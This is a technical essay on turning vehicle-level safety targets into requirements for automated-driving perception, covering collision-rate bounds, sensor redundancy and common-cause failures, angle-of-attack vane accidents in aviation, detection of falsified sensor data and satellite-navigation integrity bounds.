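The perception system also has to estimate the curvature of the lane ahead. If the camera reports too much curvature, the car slows more than it needs to and holds up the traffic behind. If it reports too little, the car enters the bend too fast and may cross into oncoming traffic. The sideways acceleration in a bend is v²/r, where v is the car's speed and r is the bend's radius, and Molloy and McDermid take a normal limit of 3 m/s² from the UN steering regulation. A car travelling at 25 m/s that mistakes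 a 150-metre bend for a 210-metre one expects to stay just within the limit, but following the bend at that speed requires 4.2 m/s². A similar error in the other direction delays the car by a few seconds. A requirement that limits only the percentage error in curvature would treat the two errors as equally serious.

In radar-based cruise control, overestimating the distance to the car ahead brings the vehicle too close, while underestimating it opens a gap that other cars cut into. A "reverse" error would report the car ahead as being behind the radar, which is impossible, so the software should reject the reading. This requirement is worth writing down even though it seems obvious, because Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

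A second person needs to check such tables. In the appendix on emergency braking, the rows for distance are reversed. They list braking too early as the effect of overestimating the distance, and braking too late as the effect of underestimating it. The cruise-control table has these effects the right way round.

The study also has larger gaps. It treats one type of sensor at a time and leaves common-mode failures, which affect several sensors at once, for later work. The published tables omit the column of derived requirements. "May result in collision" appears in so many rows that it hardly helps to rank the errors. The method is good at finding errors that could matter, but an assessor also needs to know how often they occur and how many the vehicle can tolerate.

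### Fourteen missed frames

Safety cases for automated cars tended to include a claim about crashes per million miles near the top and one about the percentage of traffic lights that a detector recognises near the bottom, with little to connect them. Aviation has a similar gap. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), several aviation guidelines give no examples of turning a numerical safety objective into a performance requirement for one item, and they don't apply to machine-learnt items.

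Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, offered a template to fill the hole for cars, the Integration Safety Case for Perception. Its central idea is the hazardous misperception pattern, a pair of conditions on a "drive", which is a sequence of snapshots of the car and its surroundings:

hazardous misperception pattern = ⟨situation, misperceptions⟩

In the situation, a particular wrong move by the car would cause a crash, as when it is waiting to turn left while another car approaches. The misperceptions are all the sequences of errors that would lead the car to make that move. A drive fits the pattern if the situation lasts for the whole drive and one of those sequences occurs during it. Missing the oncoming car in a single frame may not be enough for a drive to fit, but missing it in enough consecutive frames is.

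Each pattern then receives a share of the crash risk that the vehicle-level safety case allows for perception. The share has to cover a product of three probabilities:

P(crash | situation and misperceptions) × P(misperceptions | situation) × P(situation)

The bar means "given". Normally only the middle term depends on the detector, so when developers retrain the detector, they remeasure that term and keep most of the argument. They split the term further by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowding, until they reach the error rate in single frames, which they can measure on a test set. They must also show that no other misperception could cause a crash in that situation.

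The shares must add up to less than the total, to leave room for hazards that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest using a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes, which would leave 0.6 per cent for unlisted hazards. That works only if driverless cars crash in the same ways as people do, which is doubtful because they can make errors that people rarely make, such as braking for the moon.

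In a worked example by Salay and colleagues, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, and a lidar-based detector checks for the stopped car ten times a second. The moving car brakes gently for as long as its system registers the obstacle. Using physics and simulation, they found that the shortest interruption in braking that makes a crash unavoidable is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. But the car also has a tracker, which keeps the obstacle on record until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 in the approach.

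The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary test frames and 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones. Salay and colleagues raised these figures to 6.7 and 11 per cent to allow for sampling error. At those rates, if misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 for crowded ones. The average, weighted by how common crowded scenes are, is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. They assumed one approach every 500 metres and a crash whenever this many misses occur, which gives an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

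At ten frames a second, that allows a crash about every 126 hours, nearly 800 times the highest rate that SIL 1 permits. This is an upper bound for a research detector in a car that brakes weakly, at no more than 2.86 m/s², so it doesn't predict real crashes. Nearly nine-tenths of the bound comes from the crowded scenes. The measured miss rate was lower in those scenes, but 67 frames are too few to rule out a higher one. Collecting more crowded frames might therefore lower the bound with less effort than building a better detector.

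By contrast, assuming that misses are independent can underestimate how often the pattern occurs. Salay and colleagues concede that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it. If all the misses came from a few odd vehicles that the detector never detects, the same error rates would produce the pattern in about 7 per cent of approaches, 700 times as often as independence would imply.

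*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reused the stopped-car argument together with a perception monitor. It put the rate of the misperception pattern at 23 per cent, even after excluding two groups of data outside its operational design domain, so the argument template can also produce unfavourable results.

### When errors come in runs

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2020) presents a method that avoids assuming independence. It models a car driving at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary objects sometimes appear. The car brakes fully once its estimate of the distance to an object falls below a threshold c, and it needs a distance b to stop. Perception delivers several estimates while the true distance shrinks from c to b, and the car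 hits the object only if none of them is below c.

With independent errors, one could multiply the probabilities and get a very small number. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use a weaker fact that always holds: the chance that all the estimates fail cannot exceed the chance that any particular one does. This gives

collisions per km ≤ objects per km × P(a single estimate is too long)

If the car encounters fewer than one object per 100 km, and a single estimate is too long fewer than once in 1,000 times, the car has less than one collision per 100,000 km. If the developers have 95 per cent confidence in each figure, they can have at least 90 per cent confidence in the result, because the uncertainties add up.

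The data needed for this are practical to collect. Suppose the target is one collision per million kilometres, split into a limit of 0.001 on each of two factors, and both true rates are half their limits. About 16,000 tests of the detector and a 26,500 km road survey would then give a good chance of proving each limit, with 90 per cent confidence overall. Proving the same target by driving alone would take about 2.3 million kilometres without a collision. The developers would have to repeat that driving for a new detector, whereas the road survey would remain valid.

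This argument doesn't account for the car looking repeatedly, so a detector that misses 5 per cent of frames fails it even if it never misses two in a row. To show that a car is unsafe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead assume that errors are independent, which favours the car, and check whether it still fails to meet the target. For many real detectors, the two tests will show neither that the car is safe nor that it is unsafe, and somebody will then have to study how the errors cluster.

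### Judging errors against a model of safe driving

A more general answer is to define safe driving first and count a perception error only when it makes the car break the definition. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues for this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that came from Mobileye, where Weast was a vice president. The rules cover keeping a distance, cutting in, giving way, driving with limited visibility and avoiding crashes that others cause. Under the distance rule, a car that follows another must keep at least

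d = v_r ρ + ½αρ² + (v_r + αρ)² / 2β_r − v_f² / 2β_f

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, α is the most it might accelerate during that time, β_r is the braking it can count on, and β_f is the hardest braking that it assumes of the car in front.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, α = 0, β_r = 6 m/s² and β_f = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then about 18 metres. If the true gap is 25 metres and the radar reports 30, the rear car still responds correctly, so the five-metre error doesn't matter. If the true gap is 17 metres and the radar reports 20, the rear car fails to drop back, so the three-metre error does matter. An average of the errors would give more weight to the five-metre error.

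This is a sensible way to sort errors after a test, when someone has the true positions. It can't protect the car while driving, because the car would have to apply the rule to the same world model that contains the error. The result also depends on the formula's assumptions. If the formula assumes the car in front can brake harder, the safe distance grows and some errors that were harmless start to matter. Weast accepts this and wants each society to set such values according to its own driving customs.

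*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses RSS to mark the zones where a collision is possible and penalises a detector for missing objects there. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection jointly and includes the likely severity of a crash, so missing a pedestrian can count differently from missing a car. Both papers say that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle, because planning can still go wrong.

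### Slowing down to need less

The sensor range a vehicle needs depends on how fast it drives. Showing that sensors suffice for every possible scenario is very hard, but an automated vehicle chooses its own speed and distances, so it can compensate for weaker sensing by slowing down or keeping farther away. Johansson, Alissa and colleagues (2017), in *A Strategy for Assessing Safe Use of Sensors in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, use this to make the safety argument easier. The sensors then have to estimate their own capability correctly.

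For a stationary obstacle the sum is simple. A car at speed v with a delay t before it brakes, and braking a, needs a distance of

d = vt + v² / 2a

This is the RSS distance with a stationary car in front and no acceleration during the delay. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers 10 metres before it brakes and 33 metres while braking, so it needs to detect obstacles reliably out to about 43 metres. If fog cuts the detection range to 30 metres, solving the equation for v gives a speed limit of about 16 m/s (58 km/h). A car still travelling at 20 m/s when it detected the obstacle would hit it at nearly 13 m/s.

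At 15 metres the limit is still 10.7 m/s, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The grocery van may rely on 15 metres of clear road below 30 km/h, and it would need about 10 metres to stop under the same assumptions.

The braking figure depends on an assumption about the outside world. On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the limit in the same fog falls to 12 m/s. The calculation also assumes that obstacles are stationary. An oncoming car reduces the distance available for stopping, which lowers the limit.

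With this strategy, the safety case no longer has to make the hard claim that the vehicle can see 43 metres in fog, but it has to show that the vehicle can detect when it can see only 30, which is also hard. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system detected its reduced visibility too late or not at all. A sensor that reports a range of 50 metres when its range is 30 is more dangerous than one that correctly reports a short range. The lidar signal can provide some evidence of reduced range, since Molloy and McDermid note that fog and rain change the noise in the light that scatters back into the sensor. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping already requires the system to detect conditions that reduce its range.

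Even a detection range of "30 metres" is a simplification, since detection gets less reliable gradually with distance, and the detector starts to miss a dark coat at a shorter distance than a white van. The developers have to decide which object sets the range and how often the detector may miss it at that distance.

### Braking for things that are not there

A car that brakes whenever in doubt misses very little, but needless braking should be listed as a hazard because the car shares the road with human drivers, who, as Weast observes, often follow too closely. Weast still treats false detections mainly as a matter of comfort, because they cause no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. In the model of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a car that brakes whenever in doubt would even count as perfectly safe, since nobody drives behind it and false alarms do no harm. They say plainly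 that this is unrealistic.

Kaul and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately. For each frame they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid an object. With Δv for the closing speed, R for the distance and t for the delay, the formula for a phantom object is

a = Δv² / 2(R − Δv t)

The required braking comes from solving the stopping-distance equation for deceleration. For a missed object, the measure is the hardest braking needed at any moment of the miss, allowing for the object's own acceleration. For a phantom, it is the average braking multiplied by its duration, which gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. In one recording, a phantom stayed ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the total speed loss came to 7.2 m/s, when the car was travelling at only about 8 m/s.

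In tests of three detection systems on two public driving datasets, between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below the study's thresholds for a critical error. The number of errors was a misleading guide to their effect. On one dataset, CenterPoint produced about 40,000 phantom cars and AB3DMOT about 36,000, but AB3DMOT's lasted longer and would have caused 50 per cent more loss of speed.

The third system, BEVFusion, combines lidar with cameras. Its phantom cars had at most about a tenth of the effect of the others', but it missed more real cars than either, and those misses required more braking in total. Part of this difference may arise because Kaul and colleagues used the same confidence threshold for all three systems, although a given confidence doesn't mean the same thing in each. A detector reports an object only if its confidence in that object reaches a threshold that developers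 choose. Lowering the threshold makes it report more real objects and more phantoms.

Their figures for critical errors are also too high, because the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes. About 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the car's path. They recommend the method for finding failures worth examining, but not for certification.

Liao and colleagues trained a driving system to prioritise accuracy on the near side of each obstacle, where a collision would happen. Its planned paths then collided with recorded traffic nearly 30 per cent less often, in 0.078 per cent of cases instead of 0.111. Its general detection score fell slightly, so ranking the two versions by that score would have favoured the one with more collisions.

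They also tested detectors that combine a vehicle's lidar with roadside lidar. Adding the roadside data raised an ordinary score from 57 to 67. The gain was less than one point when the score gave more weight to the near side of each obstacle, because the combined detector tended to place obstacles slightly too far from the car.

Shifting every estimate towards the car also has a drawback, because the car brakes sooner and harder than it must when an obstacle seems nearer than it is. UL 4600 calls for manufacturers to report at least the rates of both missed and phantom objects. For the grocery van, the count of missed objects should include the tail-lift but not the bench, and each phantom should be weighted by how much braking it causes.

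## Checking sensors against one another

A van on its delivery round has no record of where everything really is, so its software can only compare a reading with other information it has, such as the previous reading, the laws of motion or another sensor's reading. Engineers build an endorsement's checks from these comparisons, and every check misses some errors.

| Check | Catches | Lets through |
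|---|---|---|
| Range limit | Impossible values, such as a van speed of 900 m/s | Any wrong value inside the limits |
| Rate limit | Sudden jumps | Slow drift, frozen values |
| Physical plausibility | Quantities that don't fit together, such as a speed that doesn't match the distance covered | Errors that shift all the quantities consistently |
| Agreement over time | Phantoms that last for a frame or two | Lasting phantoms, objects that the sensor never detects |
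| Agreement between sensor types | Errors peculiar to one technology | Errors with a shared cause, objects that only one type can detect |
| Voting among three or more channels | One wrong channel | Two channels that are wrong in the same way |

Limits on range and rate are simple to apply because they need only the sensor's own readings. A van that cannot brake harder than 10 m/s² cannot change its speed by more than 1 m/s in a tenth of a second, so the software can reject a bigger jump. But a drift of 0.05 m/s at every step stays well within that limit, and after ten seconds the speed reading is wrong by 5 m/s. A frozen reading also passes. Engineers can add a check for readings that stay constant for too long, which works on a sensor whose readings normally fluctuate but is hard to tune for one that measures something steady.

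Checks over time can also reject real objects. A child who runs out from behind a parked lorry appears in the lidar data without any history, just as a phantom does. If the software waits for three detections in a row at ten frames a second, it delays braking by 0.2 seconds, in which the van travels 1.7 metres at 30 km/h. The van needs about 10 metres to stop, so the delay doesn't matter for a wall 15 metres ahead, but it would keep the van from stopping in time for a child who appears at 11 metres. One compromise is to brake gently on the first detection and hard on the third.

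Some checks test whether sensor data are physically plausible. A solid object blocks laser light, so it leaves a gap, or shadow, in the lidar's picture of the ground behind it. If an attacker uses a laser to erase the object's echoes, the shadow remains, and some defences use it to detect the attack. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the attacker may then try to cover the shadow with false echoes too. The half-raised tail-lift at the loading bay should also leave a shadow if the van's lidar is on the roof and scans down past the plate. A lidar in the bumper would scan underneath the plate and detect no gap in the road.

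### What a different kind of sensor adds

A camera, a lidar and a radar work on different physical principles, so an error in one often does not affect the others. In *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020) argue that only redundant sensors can meet the safety requirements on perception. Specifying how much redundancy a vehicle needs is difficult because the sensors' data overlap only in part and their performance changes with the surroundings. Cassel and colleagues introduce the term "incomplete redundancy" for this problem and propose making each sensor responsible for a defined part of the information.

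For the grocery van, this means counting sensors separately for each claim. All three sensor types can measure the distance to a wall on a clear day, but in thick fog the radar may be the only one that can. Only the camera can tell whether a traffic light is red, so the van has no redundancy for that claim in any weather.

Healthy sensors also disagree slightly, because they sit in different places and take readings at different moments. A car crossing the road at 10 m/s moves half a metre in the 50 milliseconds that might separate a camera frame from a lidar sweep. The comparison therefore needs a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance go undetected.

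### The arithmetic of three channels

Suppose the camera, lidar and radar each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same obstacle is 0.001³, or one in a billion. Now suppose that 1 per cent of each sensor's misses have a cause that blinds all three at once. This is a common-cause failure: a single cause that makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. Reliability engineers usually write β for the shared fraction. With p for the miss rate of one sensor,

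joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)³

The shared part, βp, is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The independent part is still about one in a billion, so it hardly affects the sum. If one miss in a hundred has a shared cause, joint misses are 10,000 times as common as they would be if all misses were independent.

The shared part also determines which improvements are worth making. A fourth sensor with the same weakness would leave the rate at one in 100,000. If the builder makes every sensor ten times better and β stays the same, the joint rate falls only tenfold, whereas it would fall by a factor of 1,000 if the three sensors were independent. Halving β halves the joint rate even if no individual sensor improves.

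These figures assume that the van brakes if any one sensor reports an obstacle. Under two-out-of-three voting, it brakes only if at least two sensors report one, so it fails to brake for an obstacle that at least two sensors miss. If the sensors are independent, the chance of this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about three in a million. The table also gives the rate of needless braking, assuming each sensor independently reports an obstacle that isn't there on one in 1,000 stretches of clear road.

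| The van brakes if | Missed obstacles, independent | Missed obstacles, 1% shared | Phantoms, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 334 |
| at least two do | 1 in 334,000 | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 334,000 |
| all three do | 1 in 334 | 1 in 336 | 1 in 1 billion |

A van that checks 10,000 clear stretches a day would brake needlessly 30 times a day under the first rule, and about once in 33 days under two-out-of-three voting. If the sensors fail independently, the van would miss 3,000 times as many obstacles under voting as under the first rule. If a shared cause is behind 1 per cent of each sensor's misses, it would miss only about 30 per cent more, because the shared cause leads to misses under the first rule too. Phantoms can also have shared causes, such as a cloud of steam over a drain. If 1 per cent of them do, the van would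 brake needlessly about once in eight days under voting.

The sums also assume that each sensor can detect the obstacle. Radar software often discards echoes from stationary objects so that the vehicle doesn't brake for every sign and bridge. If it discards the echo from the tail-lift, and the lidar misses the tail-lift because it is mounted in the bumper, the two will outvote the camera every time.

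### Splitting an ASIL between channels

ISO 26262 lets carmakers split a safety requirement with a high ASIL into two redundant requirements with lower ASILs, which the standard calls ASIL decomposition. They can replace one ASIL D requirement with two at ASIL B, with one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A, or with one at ASIL D and one left to ordinary quality management. Each new requirement keeps the original level in parentheses, as in "ASIL B(D)". Two ASIL B channels can be easier to develop than one at ASIL D, and some complex components have no ASIL D version.

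Under the standard's conditions, each channel must be able to meet the original safety requirement alone. The channels must also be independent enough that no single cause disables both and a failure in one cannot spread to the other. Engineers look for shared power supplies, clocks, chips, housings and software libraries. Two copies of the same part don't normally qualify, because they contain the same design mistakes. The target for random hardware failures of the complete function does not change.

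Suppose the van must brake for obstacles at ASIL D, and its builder splits this requirement between a lidar channel and a radar channel, each at ASIL B(D), with separate power, computers and software teams. If the radar software discards stationary objects, the radar channel cannot meet the requirement on its own for a parked lorry, so the split is invalid for that case even if the analysis of shared faults is flawless.

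Fog can make both channels miss the same obstacle, but an analysis of shared faults doesn't cover it because fog isn't a fault. Low sun can affect a camera and a lidar together, and spray from a lorry can affect camera, lidar and radar. Vehicles carry radar mainly because it works better than the other two in fog, but that doesn't make it independent enough to justify multiplying the channels' probabilities of missing an obstacle.

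Because weather can affect all three sensors at once, multiplying their average miss rates can understate how often they all miss the same obstacle, even if no miss causes another. Suppose fog covers 1 per cent of the van's driving. Each sensor misses 5 per cent of obstacles in fog and one in 2,000 in clear air, an average of almost exactly one in 1,000. Suppose also that the misses are independent within the fog and within the clear air. In fog, all three sensors then miss the same obstacle once in 8,000 encounters (0.05³). Averaged over all the driving, that comes to one in 800,000, which is 1,250 times the one in a billion obtained by multiplying the average rates.

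A safety case therefore needs joint miss rates, measured separately for each condition, and measuring them takes a great deal of data. Suppose each of three sensors misses one obstacle in 1,000. In a test set of 10,000 encounters, each sensor will miss about ten. Even if a shared cause is behind 1 per cent of those misses, there is a 90 per cent chance that the set contains no obstacle that all three sensors missed. Finding no triple misses is almost no evidence of independence, because it shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the joint rate is below about one in 3,300. A million encounters would be enough to detect the shared cause, since it would produce about ten triple misses, while independent failures would produce practically none.

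The reference data can also hide joint misses, because people usually label driving data from the recordings of the vehicle's own camera and lidar. If fog hid a cyclist from both, the cyclist may be missing from the labels too, and the joint miss would not be counted. Developers can avoid this by placing known targets on a test track or by recording the scene from a separate position, such as a roadside mast.

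### One vane, then three

Aircraft makers have compared redundant sensors for decades, and their accident records include cases where an aircraft used too few sensors and cases where it relied on sensors that agreed but were wrong. The sensors in these accidents are small vanes on the side of the fuselage that turn with the airflow. They measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall.

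The Boeing 737 MAX had two such vanes, and its MCAS software acted on one. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) recounts that the aircraft's faulty replacement vane had caused similar trouble on the previous flight, but the crew's defect entry was incomplete and nobody fixed the problem. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes one of the nine contributing factors named by the Indonesian investigators, that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

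*Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Shin, 2026) reports that Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both vanes and activates only once. Comparing two vanes can show that they disagree but not which is wrong, so the safe response is to stop using both. Chen and Shin object that this hands control back to the pilot, whose mistakes MCAS was meant to prevent. The objection has some merit, but an aircraft can fly without MCAS. The grocery van cannot keep driving without obstacle detection, so it would have to slow or stop if its only two sensors disagreed.

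The Airbus A320 has a third vane, which lets its computers outvote a faulty one. In November 2008, maintenance workers at Perpignan in France rinsed dust off an XL Airways Germany A320 without first protecting the vanes. Three days later it took off on a check flight, number 888T. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), written by two investigators at the French accident bureau BEA, describes how water inside two of the sensors froze at cruising height and locked their vanes. BEA's final report, which Albright (2016) quotes at length, gives the angles as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both were correct for level cruise when the vanes froze, and they agreed, so the monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

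A different comparison did reveal the error. The aircraft's computers estimate its weight in two ways, one from the angle of attack and the other from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The two estimates diverged, and a message asking the crew to check the weight appeared on a cockpit display, but nobody noticed it.

Near the end of the flight, the pilots slowed down to test the protections that prevent a stall. They were at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's test manual specifies about 14,000. The frozen vanes still indicated a cruise angle, so the protections never triggered. According to BEA's *Information Sheet I*, the third vane was working and set off the stall warning, but the pilots lost control during the recovery and all seven people on board died. The Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA report lists causes besides the ice, including the crew's lack of training for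 such flights and poor coordination among the three pilots in the cockpit.

On 5 November 2014, the flight computers of an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board rejected its one good vane. The *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, the German accident bureau, explains the rule they followed. The computers take the mean of the three readings and reject any sensor that differs from it by more than a threshold. As long as sensors 1 and 2 pass this test, the computers use only those two in later calculations.

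The rule picks out the reading that differs from the others, whether or not it is correct. If two readings are equal and the third differs from them by x, the mean lies x/3 from the pair and 2x/3 from the third, so the third always reaches the threshold first.

Sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees during the climb from Bilbao. The stall protection takes over at a lower angle as the aircraft flies faster, and that angle had dropped to 4.2 degrees by the time the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. The protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute, although the co-pilot pulled the stick as much as three-quarters of the way back. A minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected sensor 3. The captain levelled out about 4,000 feet lower and had to keep pulling the stick back to stay there.

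At first, the technicians on the ground also suspected the sensor that disagreed with the other two. They suggested that the crew read out the three angles and, if necessary, switch off the unit for sensor 3. The crew tried that, and nothing changed. About 20 minutes later, the technicians realised that the two matching readings could be the frozen ones. The crew switched off unit 2, so the computers no longer had enough data to run the protection. The crew then landed safely.

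Airbus then told crews facing the same symptoms to switch off two of the three units, which disables the protection. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a directive from the European aviation regulator, later covered replacing the sensors across the A320 family. The manufacturer examined the three vanes from the A321, with BFU present, and found no damage or contamination that would explain the blockage. An independence analysis can only cover shared causes that somebody has thought of, and here the experts could not identify the cause even after examining the parts.

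The frozen vanes agreed with each other almost perfectly, but each one's readings were odd even when viewed alone. On the A321, the reading from the frozen pair stayed constant for about an hour and a half while the aircraft climbed, dived and turned. A check on each vane's own history could have caught that. Airbus had already added a related check to the larger A330, after false spikes in angle-of-attack data made one pitch down in 2008. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the revised software compares the three values and also monitors each one for consistency and oscillation. However, that change was meant to address erratic readings, not the constant readings of a frozen vane.

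### Finding false inputs

Attackers can choose errors that pass the checks. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) identifies a gap in each of the usual defences. Adding sensors of the same type doesn't help against an attacker who knows how that type works. Comparison with other vehicles fails when none is in radio range. Combining lidar and camera data makes perception more robust in ordinary conditions, but it remains vulnerable to an attacker who deceives both sensors in a coordinated way.

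Tsai and colleagues instead compare the vehicle's behaviour with a model of normal driving that combines equations of motion with machine learning. The detector scores how abnormal each sample is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. On a small test vehicle, it detected an attack that blinded the depth camera, which is a fairly easy case. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate model can produce many false alarms or misses. The detector can also flag accurate readings of unusual events, such as a horse on the ring road, that the van needs to respond to.

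Curran and colleagues complain more broadly that few defences against sensor attacks come with a proof, that every team measures success differently, and that researchers seldom find out whether an attack would make the vehicle do anything dangerous. Chen and Shin (Shin also worked on the Curran paper) do measure collisions. They designed their system, CADCA, for cars that either a person or software can drive, and they assumed that no single data source is trustworthy.

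CADCA checks many small, overlapping groups of data. Nearby vehicles broadcast their position, speed, acceleration, heading and rate of turn ten times a second, and the car measures its distance to them with its own sensors. One check compares a neighbour's speed with the change in its position, and another compares the measured distance with the distance between the two reported positions. A pair of vehicles gives 11 checks, and each further vehicle adds six.

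Suppose the car ahead is doing 10 m/s and its messages give 15. After a second its reported position has moved 10 metres instead of 15, so the check on position and speed fails, and at least one of the two must be wrong. The measured distance still fits the position, which leaves the speed as the suspect. Each failed check adds a condition of this kind:

number of false values in the group ≥ 1

Several combinations of false values usually satisfy all the conditions. Checking them all would take too long, so CADCA looks for a few plausible explanations. One has the fewest false values, another has the fewest false vehicles, and others assume that the car's own data are all correct or are the only false data. For each explanation, CADCA corrects the suspect values where it can and builds a separate picture of the surroundings. It then estimates, for each picture, the time to a collision under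 the driver's command and under the software's. If one command looks dangerous in any picture, CADCA chooses the other. If both look dangerous, it chooses the one that leaves more time in the most likely picture. This avoids a weakness of the Airbus rule, which used one version of events and discarded the data that contradicted it.

Chen and Shin ran more than 15,700 simulated cases, with one to five other vehicles near the car. The four scenarios were a car ahead that brakes suddenly, an unsafe lane change, a possible side collision and an intersection. Similar types of collision made up 98.56 per cent of the 2021 crashes in the statistics they used. In every case, at least one of the competing commands led to a crash, and success meant blocking that command.

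When a single speed value was wrong by 5 to 15 m/s, CADCA succeeded in over 98 per cent of cases in three scenarios and in at least 92.86 per cent of lane changes. It never blocked a safe command. An earlier method that estimates risk from the same kinds of data succeeded in at most 55 per cent of cases. Chen and Shin then falsified a vehicle's whole message consistently, so that the reported position was wrong by 10 to 25 metres but still matched the reported speed and heading. CADCA's success stayed above 92 per cent for sudden braking and side collisions but fell to between 42 and 64 per cent for lane changes and intersections. In those scenarios the other vehicle's next move matters most, and the false message contained no information about it.

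The hardest tests also degraded the car's own radar and camera. Success rates for sudden braking ranged from 90 to 98 per cent. In the lane-change tests, CADCA oddly did better when the sensors detected 10 per cent of objects (72 to 94 per cent success) than when they detected 90 per cent (50 to 67 per cent). These lane-change figures are all multiples of one eighteenth, so each may be based on as few as 18 cases, and they support only tentative conclusions. The detection rates set for the radar and camera also do not determine how often both miss the same vehicle, which matters most for the joint miss rate.

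Chen and Shin offer a proof that CADCA detects any false data unless an attacker changes all the data to match. The proof relies on the groups overlapping, so that at least one must contain both true and false values. However, every check has a tolerance for noise, so a small enough error passes them all. They also exclude attacks that falsify several vehicles' data in perfect agreement, because they consider the control this would require unrealistic. That may be a fair assumption about attackers, but matching errors can also occur by accident, as at Perpignan, where water from a hose froze and caused two matching false readings.

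## Attaching an error bound to each measurement

A reading that passes every comparison can still be wrong, so a safety argument needs a bound on its error. Satellite navigation has the most developed method for calculating this bound. An aircraft descending through cloud relies on signals from satellites that its manufacturer did not build and cannot inspect, so the position it calculates from them is a low-integrity input. Aviation authorities still allow pilots to rely on that position, as long as the receiver continuously calculates how large the error could be.

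### An 8-metre bound and a 35-metre limit

The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* defines the main quantities and gives their values for LPV-200, an approach that guides an aircraft down to 200 feet above the ground.

| Term | Meaning | Value for LPV-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | The largest position error that the operation can tolerate | 35 m vertically, 40 m horizontally |
| Time to alert | The longest the system may take to warn the crew of a larger error | 6 seconds |
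| Integrity risk | The probability of an error beyond the alert limit without a timely warning | At most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Protection level | A computed bound that the true error exceeds, undetected, only with a stated small probability | Recalculated throughout the approach |

The receiver cannot know its true error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. Many aircraft use an augmentation system, a ground network that monitors the satellites and broadcasts corrections. For these receivers, as Antic, Maliet and Trilles (2023), in *SBAS Protection Levels with Gauss-Markov K-Factors for Any Integrity Target*, explain, aviation standards multiply the standard deviation of the position error, σ, by a fixed factor K. If errors follow a bell curve, about one in ten million lies more than 5.33 standard deviations from zero. With a vertical σ of 1.5 metres,

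vertical protection level = 5.33 × 1.5 m ≈ 8 m

This is well below 35 metres, so the aircraft may fly the approach. It would lose that permission if σ rose above about 6.6 metres.

Protection levels are usually much larger than typical errors. FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) covers WAAS, the North American augmentation system, for the last three months of 2025. At sites in the continental United States, the 95th-percentile vertical error was 0.8 to 1.7 metres, depending on the site, while the 99th-percentile vertical protection level was 20 to 31 metres. Much of this gap is deliberate. Large errors are more common than a bell curve fitted to everyday errors would predict, so engineers use a wider curve that allows for them. The bound also has to cover faults that the network may not have detected yet.

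### Four outcomes

The true error, the protection level and the alert limit together determine whether the system has worked. Here are some examples with the 35-metre vertical limit:

| Outcome | Protection level | True error | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 8 m | 2 m | The aircraft uses a position that is good enough |
| Unavailable | 45 m | 2 m | The receiver withdraws the guidance, in this case needlessly |
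| Misleading | 8 m | 12 m | The bound is wrong, but the error is still tolerable |
| Hazardously misleading | 8 m | 50 m | The error is intolerable and the crew has no warning |

The receiver can recognise only the second outcome. The other three look the same on board, and telling them apart requires an independent record of the true position, such as the surveyed location of a ground antenna. According to the magazine Flying, WAAS had no recorded hazardously misleading events up to 2013.

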